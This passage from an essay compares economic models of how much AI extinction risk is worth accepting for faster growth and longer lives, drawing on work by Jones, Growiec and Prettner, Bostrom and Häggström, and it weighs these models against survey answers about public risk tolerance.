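In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, a figure he made up for illustration. Society decides how long to keep using AI. At first, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so a year of AI brings an expected loss of 0.06 years of consumption (1% of 6) and a gain of 0.10. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth 10, the expected loss equals the gain, and another year of AI is no longer worth the risk.

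With logarithmic utility, society should stop after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. This is lower than the formula's 40% because that is the risk at which the whole bargain has no net benefit, and society should stop before reaching it. With a curvature of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, society shouldn't start at all, even with logarithmic utility, because the first year's risk lowers expected utility by 0.12 while its growth adds only 0.10.

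In the second model, society runs the risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk that Jones finds worth taking.

| What AI brings | Curvature 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

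The 7.1% for unlimited consumption is half of the 14.3% from the formula because Jones assumes that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. At the rate he discounts the future, that growth alone would provide half of what unlimited consumption could add.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years lose their value more slowly than extra dollars. With a curvature of 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even without faster growth, so longer lives account for most of the 29% in the table.

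In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the years that people now alive can expect to live. If successful AI would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it lengthens the average life as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. For the 20 extra years in SARA's offer, the limit is 33%. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

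The public's answers therefore differ from the models' results much more on longer life than on money. If AI brings only faster growth, a cautious person in Jones's model should refuse any extinction risk above 1.9%, which is close to the risk that half of the Australians refused. If AI also halves the death rate, the same person should accept a risk of up to 26.5%.

### A much stricter model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner calculate the extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept if AI made the economy grow by 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count for 3% less than the year before, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction under logarithmic utility. The maximum falls to 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

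These limits are far lower than Jones's mainly because the model uses a much higher value of life. At a curvature of 1.5, its tables imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's six. Someone with those preferences would want nearly $700 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of death, while Jones's average American would accept it for $10. Using Jones's value of life in the same calculation raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. The 0.28% limit is closer to the public's answers, but only because the model's planner is far more cautious than people are in daily life.

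Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk, using logarithmic utility to keep the estimate conservative. The planner would give up about 25% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. The planner would give up 87.5% to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

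In another scenario, the yearly chance of extinction rises with consumption but never exceeds one in a million. The planner would still give up 1% of consumption to avoid this risk, or 78% with a discount rate of 0.2%. Economic growth of 30% a year makes these sacrifices less severe, since it would make up for a 25% cut in about a year and an 87.5% cut in about seven.

### Spending to make AI safer

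Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will build AI anyway and asks how much it should pay to lower the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

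In the model's main case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%. No amount of spending could lower that risk below 0.5%, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation, optimal spending rises to 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions and no weight on future generations, optimal spending averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of them.

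These figures, from the March 2025 version of the paper, look much too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but if a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model seems to compare a share of ten years' income with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. When the units match, the main case justifies no spending. Some spending is justified when the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and 15.8% of GDP is the optimal amount when the risk is 10%.

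A person could still use the corrected model to argue for large spending if they think the risk is 5%, as AI researchers estimated in 2023. If they think it is 1%, they would first need evidence that the money would make more difference than Jones assumes.

### What the public may be counting

In these models, concern for future generations can lower the acceptable risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, so it doesn't necessarily explain low tolerance. In Jones's first model it makes no difference, because future people share the gains as well as the risk. In the second, at a curvature of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk a person should accept for unlimited wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%, because later generations would have become rich anyway. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer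 too.

A person's limit falls much further if she thinks humanity's survival has a value of its own, which AI would not increase. Call that value *F*, and the formula becomes

*p* = *g*/(*v* + *g* + *F*).

With *v* at 6 and *g* at 0.98, a limit of 1% requires an *F* of about 91, meaning she values humanity's survival about 15 times as much as her own life. That doesn't seem extreme for someone choosing on behalf of 8 billion people.

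Jones acknowledges that his planner, like a count of expected deaths, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a formal argument for treating them differently, based on the fact that births can replace individuals who die but not an extinct species. A population that loses 1% of its members each year can last indefinitely if births replace them, but one that faces a 1% chance of extinction each year will more likely than not die out within 70 years.

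Discounting also gives little weight to people in the far future. At a curvature of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. With a 3% discount rate, wellbeing that far ahead counts for only 0.28% as much as wellbeing today. Most people would probably not agree to this in a poll.

People may also doubt that they would share in the gains. If someone thinks she has only a 10% chance of receiving the wealth, *g* falls from 0.98 to 0.098 and her limit drops from 14% to 1.6%. The same doubt about 20 extra years of life would lower a limit of 33% to about 5%, so distrust alone doesn't easily explain why people refuse a 1% risk for longer lives. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually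 willing to gamble.

The formula also ignores who creates the risk, although people usually demand more safety when someone else imposes the danger. Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we all impose deadly risks on others when we drive to work or pass on the flu. But drivers expose one another to similar dangers, and the law limits how dangerously they may drive.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save you five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, with a 1% chance of killing you and your two closest relatives. Anyone sensible would refuse, and so would every planner in these models, because saving five minutes justifies only about a 1 in 4 million risk of death for someone with 40 years left to live. The example therefore doesn't show whether people refuse because the risk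 is imposed on them or because the benefit is too small.

Finally, the public may doubt that getting the benefits requires taking the risk. Jones's thresholds assume a choice between AI now and no AI ever, and he notes that it may be better to wait until the risk is lower. Suppose a woman with 40 years left could have the same AI in ten years at a risk of 0.5%. With a curvature of 2, the highest risk she should accept today falls from 14% to about 4%, because by refusing she would lose ten years of the benefit instead of all of it.

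In Bostrom's models, the best delay before launching AI is usually a few years at most. On his basic assumptions, launching at a 5% risk gives people now alive an average of 1,330 more years, while waiting ten years to cut the risk to 0.5% gives them about 1,090. However, he assumes that 1 in 40 people dies each year, about 200 million, when his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. With the real death rate, the advantage of launching now falls from about 240 years to about 35.

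If AI would add only 20 years of life, waiting becomes the better choice, giving an average of about 58 more years compared with 57 for launching now. The 80% of Australians who supported a ten-year delay were therefore choosing well for themselves if they expected modest medical progress, but not if they expected AI to end ageing.

### Mistake or missing information

The case for calling low tolerance a mistake is partly that people will die while the world waits for AI. If AI could extend everyone's life by decades, refusing a 1% risk would lose far more years of life than it saved. People's poll answers also conflict with the risks they take for money, which are the basis for the $10 million value of a life. A builder who accepts extra pay for dangerous work but refuses a much better bargain in a poll may just have been put off by the word "extinction". This is more likely because people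 have trouble with small probabilities.

But economists can't be sure that they are using the right preferences either. They estimate the value of life from very small risks to one person at a time, and curvature from choices about money. Growiec and Prettner concede that it isn't obvious whether a person's attitude to uneven income is related to her willingness to risk extinction. When the curvature rises from 1 to 2, the highest extinction risk worth taking for faster growth in Jones's model falls from 35% to 4.9%, so a small error in the curvature could matter more than any mistake a survey respondent makes.

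Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of what people care about. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would reject even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to override such preferences, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anybody builds superintelligence. SARA suggests that he underestimates people's willingness to accept such a risk, since about half of the Australians surveyed did not refuse a 1% risk for a much smaller gain in lifespan. His argument for consent would still apply even if the public's limit were 10%.

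Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on the reason for it. Someone who can't tell 1% from 10% might change their mind after learning the difference. Someone who doubts they would share in the gains is objecting that the model's *g* is too high, and someone who thinks extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths is objecting that *F* is missing. Pollsters could separate these reasons by changing the offer. If many more people accepted a 1% risk once the question guaranteed everyone an equal share of the benefits, distrust would explain their earlier refusals, and it would have been wrong to call those refusals irrational based on a model that assumed equal shares.
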